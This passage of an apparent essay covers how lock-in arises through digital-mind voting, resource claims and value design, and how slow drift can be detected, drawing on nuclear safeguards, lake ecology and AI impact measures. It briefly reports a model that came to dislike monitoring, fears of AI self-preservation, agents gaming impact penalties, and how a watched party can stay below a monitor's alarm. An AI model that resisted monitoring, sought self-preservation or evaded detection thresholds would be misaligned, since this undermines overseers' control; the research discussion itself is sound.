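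Whether pausing a mind harms it depends partly on how long the pause lasts and whether anyone intends to end it. Bostrom and Shulman compare running a copy of a human brain on a computer to waking from a coma, and the comparison seems to fit a pause even better. A mind paused for a night loses almost nothing, but putting a healthy person into a painless coma for a century without her consent would be a serious crime. Even if she woke in perfect health, her friends would be dead and her skills useless. If nobody intends to end the pause, the mind gets no more life than it would if it were deleted.

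Still, a long pause is surely better than deletion for a mind that wants to live, and some minds might agree to one in advance. Unlike deletion or continued running, storage also leaves later generations free to decide either way. But it only postpones the claim. A society that stored ten billion minds would owe each of them a decision, and if it decided that they all had a right to resume, it would have to accommodate them all at once.

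### Votes that only the majority can take back

If each digital mind has a vote, a large enough population of them will control the government. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would include control over benefits and the system of property rights. In the example above, humans could repeal digital suffrage by a simple majority through the nineteenth month, but in the twentieth they would need digital votes. If repeal took a two-thirds majority, digital voters could block it about a month sooner.

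New digital voters could cause problems even if they aren't hostile. Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause. They conclude that society would have to change the rule of one person, one vote, or regulate the making of such minds. One of their proposals is that anyone who copies herself must share her vote with the copies. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power. This works less well after fifty years, when the copies have lived separate lives and are different people in every way that matters, but each still has almost no vote. The proposal also doesn't cover minds made by a company, which has no vote to share.

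In work that Will and colleagues describe, Goldstein and other colleagues favour giving AI systems the vote because the systems would then have less reason to disempower humanity. They would cap the AI share of the vote or choose representatives by lot. A cap would keep humans in control, but it would lock in an inequality that grows with the number of digital minds. If digital minds were limited to 20 per cent of the vote, then after their numbers had been doubling for twenty-four months, one human vote would count for as much as 84 digital ones.

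All these schemes assume that somebody can count the minds. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. He would count a hundred minds, but others might count one. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman adapt the spirit of human-rights declarations to beings that may not fit the concepts behind those declarations. This objection seems strongest for voting systems, which cannot work without a settled answer about who counts as a voter.

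Legal rights short of the vote could also be hard to withdraw. Corporations are already legal persons. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects economic arguments for giving AI agents similar rights. An agent that can own property, make contracts and sue can pay lawyers to argue for more rights. Cancelling its rights later would mean voiding its contracts and seizing its property, which would harm the humans who had done business with it.

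### Claims on a shared fund

Digital minds could put pressure on the resources humans rely on by being numerous and having needs, even if their wealth never compounded faster than everyone else's.

Suppose a fund pays each of eight billion people $1,000 a month, and digital minds, whose number doubles every month, join on equal terms. After twenty months everybody gets about $430, and after twenty-four about $46. The new minds would presumably produce a great deal, which could enlarge the fund, but it would soon have to double every month to keep payments level. Most people could not live comfortably on $46 a month, though a digital mind might.

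Dividing the money by need would be worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. Giving that energy to the digital minds would then sustain 120 times as much life. Humans could therefore lose out under ordinary principles of fairness, even if nobody is greedy or hostile.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", individuals far better than any human at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might feel much greater pleasure than people can, or fit thousands of years of experience into one year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate super-beneficiaries with large numbers of digital minds, because their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds can multiply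 so fast. The distinction matters for policy because limiting the number of minds would be enough if each had only an ordinary claim, but not if a single mind could have a stronger claim than a whole city.

The compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They expect digital minds to create so much wealth that this share would still make people vastly richer than they are now. If they are right, each side would do almost as well as if it took everything. The arrangement would be hard to maintain once humans are heavily outnumbered, because the stronger party, like Fearon's aggressor, would need some way to bind itself. One of their suggestions is to make most of the new minds want to keep the bargain.

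### Choosing what the next generation wants

Societies have changed partly because children do not inherit all their parents' values. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that this source of change could end when people can design the next generation. Most new beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and people might eventually be able to design biological children in a similar way.

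A dictator with this ability would hardly need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. MacAskill thinks that values could become fixed without a dictator too. He mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and people with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning people who give each new mind the accepted values of the day could stop moral progress by accident. Elections could remain free while 95 per cent of voters held opinions their makers had chosen. In other cases, it takes about a generation for people to lose the wish to go back, but these minds would never have had that wish.

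The safeguard that Shulman and Bostrom propose for humans relies on the same power to choose what new minds want. They defend it by pointing out that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, since there is no natural default. A digital mind also might not have suppressed desires that conflict with the chosen ones, whereas a genetically engineered child might. Many people would still find it demeaning to create someone to be content with a lower place. According to a summary by Will and colleagues, Andreas Mogensen argues that the existing objections to creating willing AI servants fail but that the unease is still warranted. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent offers little protection when the maker has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a vast underclass.

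Developers cannot yet choose preferences nearly this precisely, so for now they are more likely to lock in values they didn't intend than ones they did. Will and colleagues describe an experiment in which James Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to claim that it was conscious. The model then also expressed preferences that the researchers had not trained into it, such as a dislike of being monitored.

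If developers become better at shaping the values of digital minds, they could aim for minds that keep questioning those values. MacAskill prefers this because a mind with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values is more likely to try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will do it, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind review and, if necessary, veto later changes to its motives. This would catch drift, but not a bad choice the mind's maker made at the start, because the saved version would share the mistake.

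### Limiting creation without denying moral status

Slowing the growth would be the surest way to avoid these problems, and it need not imply that digital minds matter less than people. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would very probably limit how often people used it, without valuing the babies any less. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or issue a fixed number of permits. Such a rule depends on how fast a being can reproduce, not on what it is made of, so it passes the paper's test against discrimination.

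A bond for a mind that doesn't age would have to cover its running costs indefinitely. If a mind costs $100 a year to run and safe investments return 2 per cent after inflation, the bond would be $5,000. That would prevent destitution, but someone with $1 billion could still afford bonds for 200,000 new minds. Bonds therefore protect the welfare fund better than they protect elections, for which a quota would work better.

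Bradford Saad, whose work Will and colleagues also summarise, describes gentler measures, including taxes, liability rules and licences that become stricter as a system shows more signs of mattering morally. He would also steer investment toward AI systems that are less likely to matter morally, since these could do much of the useful work without having moral claims.

Limits on copying face two serious objections. The first is that they would restrict the freedom of digital minds that want to reproduce, and might restrict them far more than a similar rule would restrict humans. This restriction seems worth accepting, since the garden-waste example suggests that people would accept it for themselves. The second objection concerns enforcement. A hidden computer could hold a large population, so Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest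 a digital inspector that reports only whether it found a crime and then forgets the rest, but this would still be a great deal of surveillance, and whoever controlled the inspectors would have considerable power.

Sixty-five people answered Caviola and Saad's question about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. Setting aside whether anyone could enforce it, only eight thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to prepare. Critics pointed out that computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, so the population could grow faster when it ended. In the copying example, starting with ten million minds instead of 10,000 would cut the time to a digital majority from twenty months to ten.

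Growth in the number of digital minds is reversible in itself, because people can stop adding minds and can store existing ones, though storing them does some moral harm. Reversing it becomes much harder once the minds have a majority of votes, or once their makers have given them a settled wish to keep things as they are.

### Would refusing standing also be a lock-in?

Humans could try to avoid the problem by never recognising digital minds. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so wrongly and permanently denying them recognition would affect nearly everyone who ever lives. He argues that the mistake could become permanent because people who own AI systems would get used to the benefits, and companies would train the systems not to ask for rights. The lack of complaints would then seem to confirm that the systems had no grounds for complaint.

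Those who oppose AI personhood also have strong reasons. Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio fears legal rights would prevent people from shutting down systems that may already be developing an instinct for self-preservation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for a global ban on AI personhood, and labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers support the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes the demand "No AI Personhood". But the writer Heather Alexander argues that designing sentient AI to remain without rights would amount to bringing back slavery. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend AI rights for the benefit of humans, partly because an AI that can own property and rely on contracts has more to lose by turning against people.

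A legislature can give digital minds the vote more easily than it can take the vote away once they are a majority. This is a good reason to delay full political rights, but a weaker reason to delay protection from cruelty or deletion, since a later apology would not help a mind that no longer existed. Delay keeps the most options open if people also store the minds they stop running and limit how many they make, but without those measures it mainly protects the minds' owners.

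Some legislatures have begun to decide whether AI systems can be legal persons. According to Will and colleagues, Idaho and Utah bar courts and agencies from treating them as such, and by June 2026 Tennessee had passed a law excluding AI from its definition of a person. A Missouri bill to deny AI personhood passed the state Senate in May 2026, but the House blocked it after industry objected. In Argentina, by contrast, President Javier Milei has proposed a "non-human corporation" that would be a legal person run by AI agents.

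These decisions are coming before most experts expect digital minds to exist. In the 2025 survey, the median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants expected about half of the public to support basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent to support civil rights, ten years after the first one appeared. The public shows little interest now. In a later survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, which Will and colleagues cite, AI suffering came last among sixteen concerns about AI.

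Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith have since interviewed 29 experts about how to govern digital minds. Most thought it was too early to legislate, partly because early rules could be hard to reverse. All 27 who discussed the American bans had concerns about them, for example that they might prevent useful trade between humans and AI systems. The worry about reversing early rules applies at least as much to Milei's proposal. A later parliament could repeal a ban with one vote, but to abolish a class of corporations it would also have to decide what to do about their property, their debts and the agents that ran them.

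## Can a slow sequence be detected in time?

Most of Caviola and Smith's experts preferred to wait before legislating on digital minds. Waiting is safe only if someone notices in time that options are being lost. That person has to detect change, work out which changes belong to the same process, and recognize that reversing them is getting harder. Statistical methods are good at detecting change but help less with the other two tasks.

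### Small departures in a running total

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test for factory inspectors in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. An inspector who judged each batch on its own would catch a machine that had broken, but might miss one that had slipped slightly out of adjustment, because no single batch looked wrong. Page's test added up these small departures. Engineers still use such cumulative-sum charts mainly to detect gradual shifts, according to Maghsoodloo's 2013 lecture notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*.

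Suppose a government issues an average of 100 emergency orders a year, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two years in three fall between 80 and 120. Then the average rises to 105 and stays there. The rise is only a quarter of the standard deviation, so nobody could see it in any one year. But the total excess grows in proportion to the number of years, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of years, because high and low years partly cancel out. After 144 years, the expected excess is 720 orders, which is three times the total's standard deviation of 240. Statisticians commonly treat a difference that large as a reason to investigate.

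Detection would take twelve years if each period were a month, and 144 years if each were a year, which is longer than most national constitutions have lasted. It helps only if the point of no return comes later than that. Even 144 periods is optimistic, because the total then has only an even chance of being above the line. For a 95 per cent chance, the government's critics would need about 345 periods.

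Slower drift takes longer to detect, and more of it accumulates in the meantime. If the average had risen by 2.5 orders instead of 5, the total would have taken 576 years to stand out by the same margin. By then the government would have issued 1,440 extra orders, twice as many as in the faster case. Someone who wants to avoid notice can therefore take more in total by going more slowly.

Page's test improves on a plain running total by keeping a score:

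Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far the latest reading lies above normal, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance that the test subtracts each time. The alarm sounds when S passes a chosen level h. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period cannot push it low enough to hide a later drift. With k at 0.125 and h at 13, the test would catch the drift in the example after a little over 80 periods on average and give a false alarm about once every thousand periods. A lower h would catch the drift sooner but give more false alarms.

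None of this is necessary when people can count what is changing, as a health ministry can count the midwifery schools that are open. The difficulty arises with things people can only estimate, such as trust in the courts or the bargaining power of workers.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Inspectors who guard against the theft of nuclear material have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons. Its 2022 glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country removes a "significant quantity" of material in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg.

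At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare the plutonium that should be in a plant with the plutonium they find. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If the material comes in separate items, such as fuel rods, the answer should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

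Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium, are especially hard to check. At the Rokkasho plant in Japan, 8 kg would be about 0.1 per cent of a year's plutonium (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Measurement errors at such plants are typically about 1 per cent, ten times that amount. The agency's 2022 glossary still gives 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty.

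Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller, who used the formula

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where A is the plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings and σ is the relative error. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. Setting the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero keeps false alarms to 5 per cent, and a loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For Rokkasho, with one stocktaking a year, E came to 246 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities.

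Checking more often helps because less nuclear material passes through the plant between checks. It can also reveal a theft sooner. *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2021) points out that a yearly balance may not reveal a theft until months after it began. But very frequent checks produce more false alarms. A full stocktaking also takes about a week, so inspectors who want frequent figures have to estimate much of the material inside the running plant.

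Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla (2012), in *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards*, measured how much it helps a thief to steal slowly. They simulated a plant that balanced its plutonium accounts every eight hours and applied Page's test. The thief took 8 kg in every scenario, but over a different length of time in each. They ran each scenario a hundred times, with the usual instruments and with a more precise X-ray instrument then under development.

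| Time taken to remove 8 kg | Caught with usual instruments | Caught with better instruments at the main measuring tanks | Caught with better instruments at two further tanks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 hours | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 hours | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 600 hours | 24% | 65% | 98% |
| 1,200 hours | 21% | 33% | 75% |

With the usual instruments, spreading the theft over fifty days instead of four cut the chance of detection from 92 to 21 per cent. In runs of 1,600 hours without any theft, the alarm sounded 3 per cent of the time. Shoman and colleagues explain that as measurement error grows, the chance of detecting a real loss falls towards the false-alarm rate, until an alarm carries almost no information. Better instruments made a large difference. People trying to protect society's options might likewise gain more from better measurements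 than from a cleverer test.

The IAEA also bases its deadlines for detecting a loss of nuclear material on something like a point of no return, when a country could have turned the material into bomb parts. It estimates that this would take seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds, and one to three months from spent fuel. Few people who worry about other kinds of lock-in can estimate how long they have before such a point.

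The record at real plants also suggests caution. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked for eight months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff spotted the problem before the safety staff, several of whose instruments were faulty. But four years earlier, officials from the operator and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

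Small yearly errors can also add up. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by a Japanese citizens' group, notes that the amount of plutonium unaccounted for may be below 8 kg in any one year but exceed 8 kg over several years. In January 2003 Dawn reported that the reprocessing plant at Tokaimura had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. An official attributed this mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation. Japan later said that most of the missing plutonium had gone into waste or decayed, leaving 59 kg unexplained. An instrument that always reads slightly low can produce the same steady shortfall as repeated small thefts.

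After people detect a discrepancy, they may take years to agree on what it means, even when it involves a substance they know how to weigh. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokaimura could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed that powder had stuck to the equipment, but it could measure this powder only to within about 15 per cent, so the inspectors could not rule out that somebody had taken 8 kg. They asked the operator to cut the equipment open. According to Lyman, the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public, and resolving it then took two years and $100 million.

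### Which movements belong together?

A guardian would usually watch many indicators instead of one. Suppose twenty-five of them each drift by a quarter of their normal variation. Watched separately, each takes 144 periods to stand out. If their random variations are independent, the total of all twenty-five stands out after six. If bad years tend to affect all of them together, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, the total takes about 34 periods. Knowing which changes to add up can therefore make detection much faster.

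However, the watcher has to choose the group of indicators in advance, because 25 indicators can form more than 33 million groups, and somebody who searches through them will find many that seem to be drifting together by chance. A sum also cannot show how changes interact. In Hungary under Orbán, the danger in the budget rules came from how they worked together, which a count of new laws would not have shown.

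The IAEA works backwards from the outcome, using what it calls acquisition path analysis. Its analysts list plausible sequences of steps by which a country could obtain material for a bomb. One such path is to divert spent fuel, extract the plutonium secretly at a known plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysts do not judge whether the country intends to follow any path. Leaving intent out would also suit a body that watches for lock-in, because small steps often have no plan behind them, as Altman and Lee found with seizures of land.

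Listing paths catches only the sequences that somebody has thought of. Shoman and colleagues avoid this problem by training neural networks to predict how a plant behaves when nothing is wrong, then raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from the predictions too often. In simulations this did better than the traditional test, though only after they had solved several practical problems. The method still requires data from a period when nothing is wrong.

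### Slower recovery near a threshold

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. This effect, called critical slowing down, is a sign that going back is getting harder, which movement alone does not show.

The shallow lake from earlier, with b at 0.6, recovers more slowly as it nears its threshold. If heavy rain washes a little extra phosphorus into the clear lake when there are 50 farms on the shore, half the effect disappears in 1.7 units of the model's time. With 100 farms this takes about 12 units, and with 102, one short of the number that turns the lake green, about 62. The water looks clear in all three cases, but near the threshold the processes that remove extra phosphorus only just outpace those that recycle it. Someone who timed the recoveries would therefore have good reason to treat the 103rd application differently from the 50th.

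The weather constantly disturbs the lake, so nobody has to do it on purpose. When the effects of each disturbance last longer, the next one arrives before they have faded. Phosphorus levels then vary more widely, and successive measurements become more alike (rising autocorrelation). In the model, the same weather produces nearly seven times as much variance with 100 farms as with 50. A deliberate test could be dangerous by then, because with 102 farms, raising the lake's phosphorus by 9 per cent would turn it green.

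Experiments have confirmed the effect in living systems. Annelies Veraart and colleagues, in *Recovery Rates Reflect Distance to a Tipping Point in a Living System* (2012), exposed cyanobacteria to gradually stronger light until the population collapsed. They diluted the population from time to time, and it took longer to recover as the collapse approached. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years they added predatory fish to change its food web, and compared it with an unaltered neighbouring lake. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

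In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised two lakes and set limits in advance for two warning signs, variance and autocorrelation. When one lake passed the limits, they stopped fertilising it, and it soon resembled a third lake that they had never fertilised. They kept fertilising the second lake, which developed a large bloom of algae. This is the best evidence that people can detect a gradual change and stop it in time, but the researchers controlled the only cause of the change and could stop fertilising at once.

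A warning may come too late when people can only remove the cause slowly. Reinette Biggs, Carpenter and William Brock studied this with a model of a lake fishery in *Turning Back from the Brink* (2009). Managers could prevent a collapse from overfishing even if they acted quite late, because they could ban fishing immediately. They had to act much earlier when the cause was shoreline development, because the shoreline would take years to restore. The warning signs often increased sharply only after the collapse had begun. Most of the social changes covered here are closer to shoreline development because they are slow to reverse.

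False alarms are also common. Sarah Burthe and colleagues looked for the signs in long records of 55 kinds of aquatic plants and animals, in *Do Early Warning Indicators Consistently Predict Nonlinear Change in Long-Term Ecological Data?* (2016). Of the cases with a warning, a turning point in the population, or both, only 9 per cent had both when the sign was variance, and 13 per cent when it was autocorrelation. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues had similar results with plankton from lakes around the world, in *Early Warning Signals Have Limited Applicability to Empirical Lake Data* (2023). Most indicators did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were of the kind that the theory describes.

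Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explain in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) why studies of past collapses can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Some systems collapse by chance, without approaching any threshold. In simulations, the records of these systems often showed the warning signs anyway. A researcher who examines only systems that collapsed may therefore see signs of an approaching threshold where there was none.

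Some thresholds give no such sign. In *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur With No Warning* (2010), Hastings and Derin Wysham found model ecosystems that shift abruptly without slowing beforehand. The midwifery school closures would give no sign either, because while one school remains, the ministry can reopen another about as fast as before. After the last closure, it can't reopen any. The ministry would do better to count the schools that could still supply teachers, since that number falls from three to two to one before reaching zero.

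### Learning what cannot be undone

Nobody could write down every way back for a whole society, so it would help if a computer could learn from data which changes are irreversible. In Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, the method is to give each state of a simulated world a score, h, that rises over time as much as possible on average. In symbols, a neural network maximises the average of

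h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, with a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit. If the world moves from A to B as often as from B to A, the network gains nothing by scoring them differently. If it often moves from A to B but rarely back, B gets a higher score.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 49 squares, some of which held vases. An agent wandered the grid at random and broke any vase it walked into. The score stayed level while the agent moved and rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. In a puzzle game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, the score rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. A designer could penalize an AI agent for such rises so that it avoids damage it can't repair.

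Because the rises add up, a hundred broken vases count about a hundred times as much as one. This improves on measuring whether the exact starting state can still be reached, since Krakovna and colleagues found that reachability to be zero in both cases. Adding the rises would also work for a series of steps that are each slightly easier to take than to undo. But a chain of fully reversible steps scores zero, as in the retracing argument. The network would score closing the last midwifery school differently from closing an earlier one only if its description of the world included the other schools.

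Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. When they added a clock to the grid, the score rose steadily with the clock, since clocks never run backwards. Many measures of a society also rise with time, such as the age of its buildings and the number of books ever published. The score also depends on who is acting. If the data came from an expert who mends broken pottery, the network might learn that broken vases naturally become whole. The researchers avoid this by using an agent that acts at random, but nobody can run a country at random to collect data.

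*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, later simplified the task by training a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the network can't predict the order, the program treats the change as reversible. If it predicts the order easily, the program can block the action that caused the change. Both methods learn from repeated observations of the same small world, but a society has only one history, and the irreversible steps that matter most may never have happened before.

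### Measuring a society

A society is harder to monitor than a plant or a lake partly because people don't agree on a unit of measurement. Even the 8 kg figure is disputed. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). If the agency adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so the choice of figure is a political matter among the countries that fund it. No one has a comparable unit for lost political influence or moral diversity, and any proposed unit would favour some people's view of which options matter.

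Deciding what counts as normal is also hard. *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes how Page's test deals with instruments that consistently read too high or too low. The test estimates the usual error during an initial period and subtracts it from later readings. In the paper's examples, the theft begins only after this period. If it had begun earlier, the test would have included it in the usual error. A guardian set up today would have the same problem with trends that began decades ago. If it updated its baseline every few years, it could miss a slow change altogether.

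People also change their behavior when they are watched. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records and borrowing material from another site while inspectors visit. Lyman notes that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards considered full cooperation between the agency, the country and the operator the most important factor in their success. Inspectors would lack that cooperation in the cases that matter most. Someone who knew the score in Page's test could stop whenever it neared the alarm level, wait for the allowance to bring it down, and start again, and Schelling's child at the waterside could do the same without using statistics.

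Better monitoring would not solve the problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the digital-minds example with monthly doubling, a government that waited until digital minds were 1 per cent of all minds would have seven months before they became the majority.

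The Rokkasho reprocessing plant illustrates the dilemma too. Japan has promised not to produce more plutonium than it can use, but analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, question whether it can keep that promise. Measuring the plutonium would not reveal the problem they describe: Japan is "entrapped" in reprocessing because the government's commitments to local communities make running the plant effectively inevitable.

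Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct and keeping them that way. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. Under his approach, someone has to check that the options are still easy to correct.

### Trying to go back

The most direct check is a trial reversal, which means undoing a step temporarily to find out whether it can still be undone. A ministry could reopen a closed school for a year, or a firm could do its accounts without AI for a month. This would reveal problems that charts of past data don't show, such as a lapsed licence, a retired expert or a neighbour who now refuses permission.

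AI researchers have automated a version of this. As Rahaman and colleagues describe, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second program to return a simulated world to its starting state after the main program had acted. When the second program's predicted performance is poor, the main one has probably done something hard to undo.

Stockholm tried something similar with a charge on driving into the city centre. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson recounts in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges: An Overview* (2014) that the city introduced the charge in January 2006 and removed it at the end of July. Traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial, and most of it came back afterwards, though not all, perhaps because some drivers had formed new habits. Although the charge had been easy to remove, the trial changed people's minds about it. Many residents had opposed it beforehand,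 but in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back.

One successful trial proves little about a long sequence. After n independent trials without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier sequence of a hundred independent steps would require a failure rate below one in 2,000, and showing that would take about 6,000 successful trials. Testing the steps separately could also miss how they depend on one another. A ministry that reopened the hill school while the other two were still running would not learn what would happen if all three were closed. It would have to test several reversals together, which would cost much more.

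People may also cooperate with a trial because they know it will end. An owner who would demand a very high price to sell her plot back to the town might lend it for a summer. Some trials would do harm, such as pausing a population of digital minds to test whether it can be done. A body that can only veto could not order a trial.

Trial reversals are most informative when people repeat them and record what each one required. If reopening a school took 6 months a decade ago, 12 months five years ago and 24 months now, going back is getting harder, whatever the reason. The ministry can see this trend while it is still able to reopen the school.

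## Which step could a veto-only body block?

A body can know that going back is getting harder and still lack the authority to stop the steps responsible. Suppose a veto-only body detects lock-in perfectly and knows how many midwifery schools are left, where the lake's threshold lies and how long it would take to undo all the steps taken so far. Its mandate is to forbid irreversible acts, so what it can stop depends on how it applies "irreversible" to one act in a series.

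A veto-only body could judge each act alone, as if nobody had taken any of the others, or judge it from the state in which people actually take it. It could also set a cumulative budget, adding up the losses since a fixed date and forbidding any act that takes the total over a limit. Or it could forbid any act after which people could no longer keep all the protected options open, whatever they did next. The table shows where each rule would stop three of the earlier sequences.

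| Rule | Closing three midwifery schools | Adding farms around the lake | Forty small steps, each taking five moves to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each act alone | Never | Never | Never |
| Judge each act in context | At the last school | At the 103rd farm | Never |
| Judge the total since a fixed date | At the last school, or earlier | At the 103rd farm, or earlier | At the third step, if the limit is ten moves |
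| Judge whether people can still keep the options open | At the last school, or earlier if that school is failing | At the 103rd farm, or later if farms can close quickly | Wherever the body decides that an option no longer counts as open |

### One act at a time

Every step in a cumulative sequence is reversible on its own, so a body that judged each step separately would approve all of them. A body could easily do this without intending to, by deciding applications one by one and keeping no record of earlier ones.

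Judging acts in context is a clear improvement, because the body would then stop the ministry from closing its last school. With the lake, the answer depends on when the body assumes the reversal would happen. If it asked only whether people could undo the 103rd farm next month, it would approve the farm, because closing it that soon would keep the water clear. The body has to ask whether people could still undo the farm's effects after the lake has finished responding.

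This rule doesn't help with the forty small steps, because each takes the same five moves to undo. The body compares each new state only with the one just before it, so it never considers the total change since the first step.

### Compared with what?

Whether the body blocks any step can depend on its baseline, the state with which it compares each step. Suppose it uses the reachability score from earlier and forbids any act that would bring the score below 0.9. If it scores the way back to the state just before each act, every step gets 0.95 and all forty pass, although the way back to the start then scores only 0.13. If it applies the same limit to the way back to the start, the score is 0.95 after one step and just over 0.90 after two, but would be 0.86 after a third, so the body forbids the third step.

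The body also has to keep its starting date fixed. If people took one step a year and the body moved the date forward every two years, it would never see a score below 0.90 and would never forbid anything.

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from doing needless damage penalize them for changing the world, so they have to choose a baseline, the state that counts as unchanged. One choice is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to cross the room, which it can do without touching the dish. But agents penalized for any loss of reachability since the start took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it, an irreversible change.

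A veto-only body can't take away anyone's dinner, but with the same baseline it would make a related mistake by counting every change since the starting date, including changes nobody chose. After a bad drought, it might refuse the next farmer who applied because the drought alone had brought total change to the limit.

Designers can avoid blaming the agent for other people's acts by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent does not interfere. This inaction baseline causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues show with a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The agent earns a reward for rescuing the vase. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, and the agent is penalized for every difference from that world.

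An agent should sometimes undo its own effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind itself. But Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing something done long ago may cause severe harm, since other people have made decisions that depend on it. To undo a society's steps, somebody would also have to describe what the world would have been like without them. That may be feasible for one railway over ten years, but over a century it would be guesswork.

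The third choice, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for each effect and has no reason to put the vase back. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, described this as the option that researchers then considered best. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, partly to avoid penalising the same action repeatedly.

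This baseline also hides cumulative change the most, because whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the normal world at the next step. Researchers partly correct for this by predicting how the world would develop with and without the agent's latest action if the agent then did nothing more. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building is then penalized when it lets go, rather than when the vase lands. But Vika gives a case where this fails. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. The collision is then the default outcome, so driving through the light adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one.

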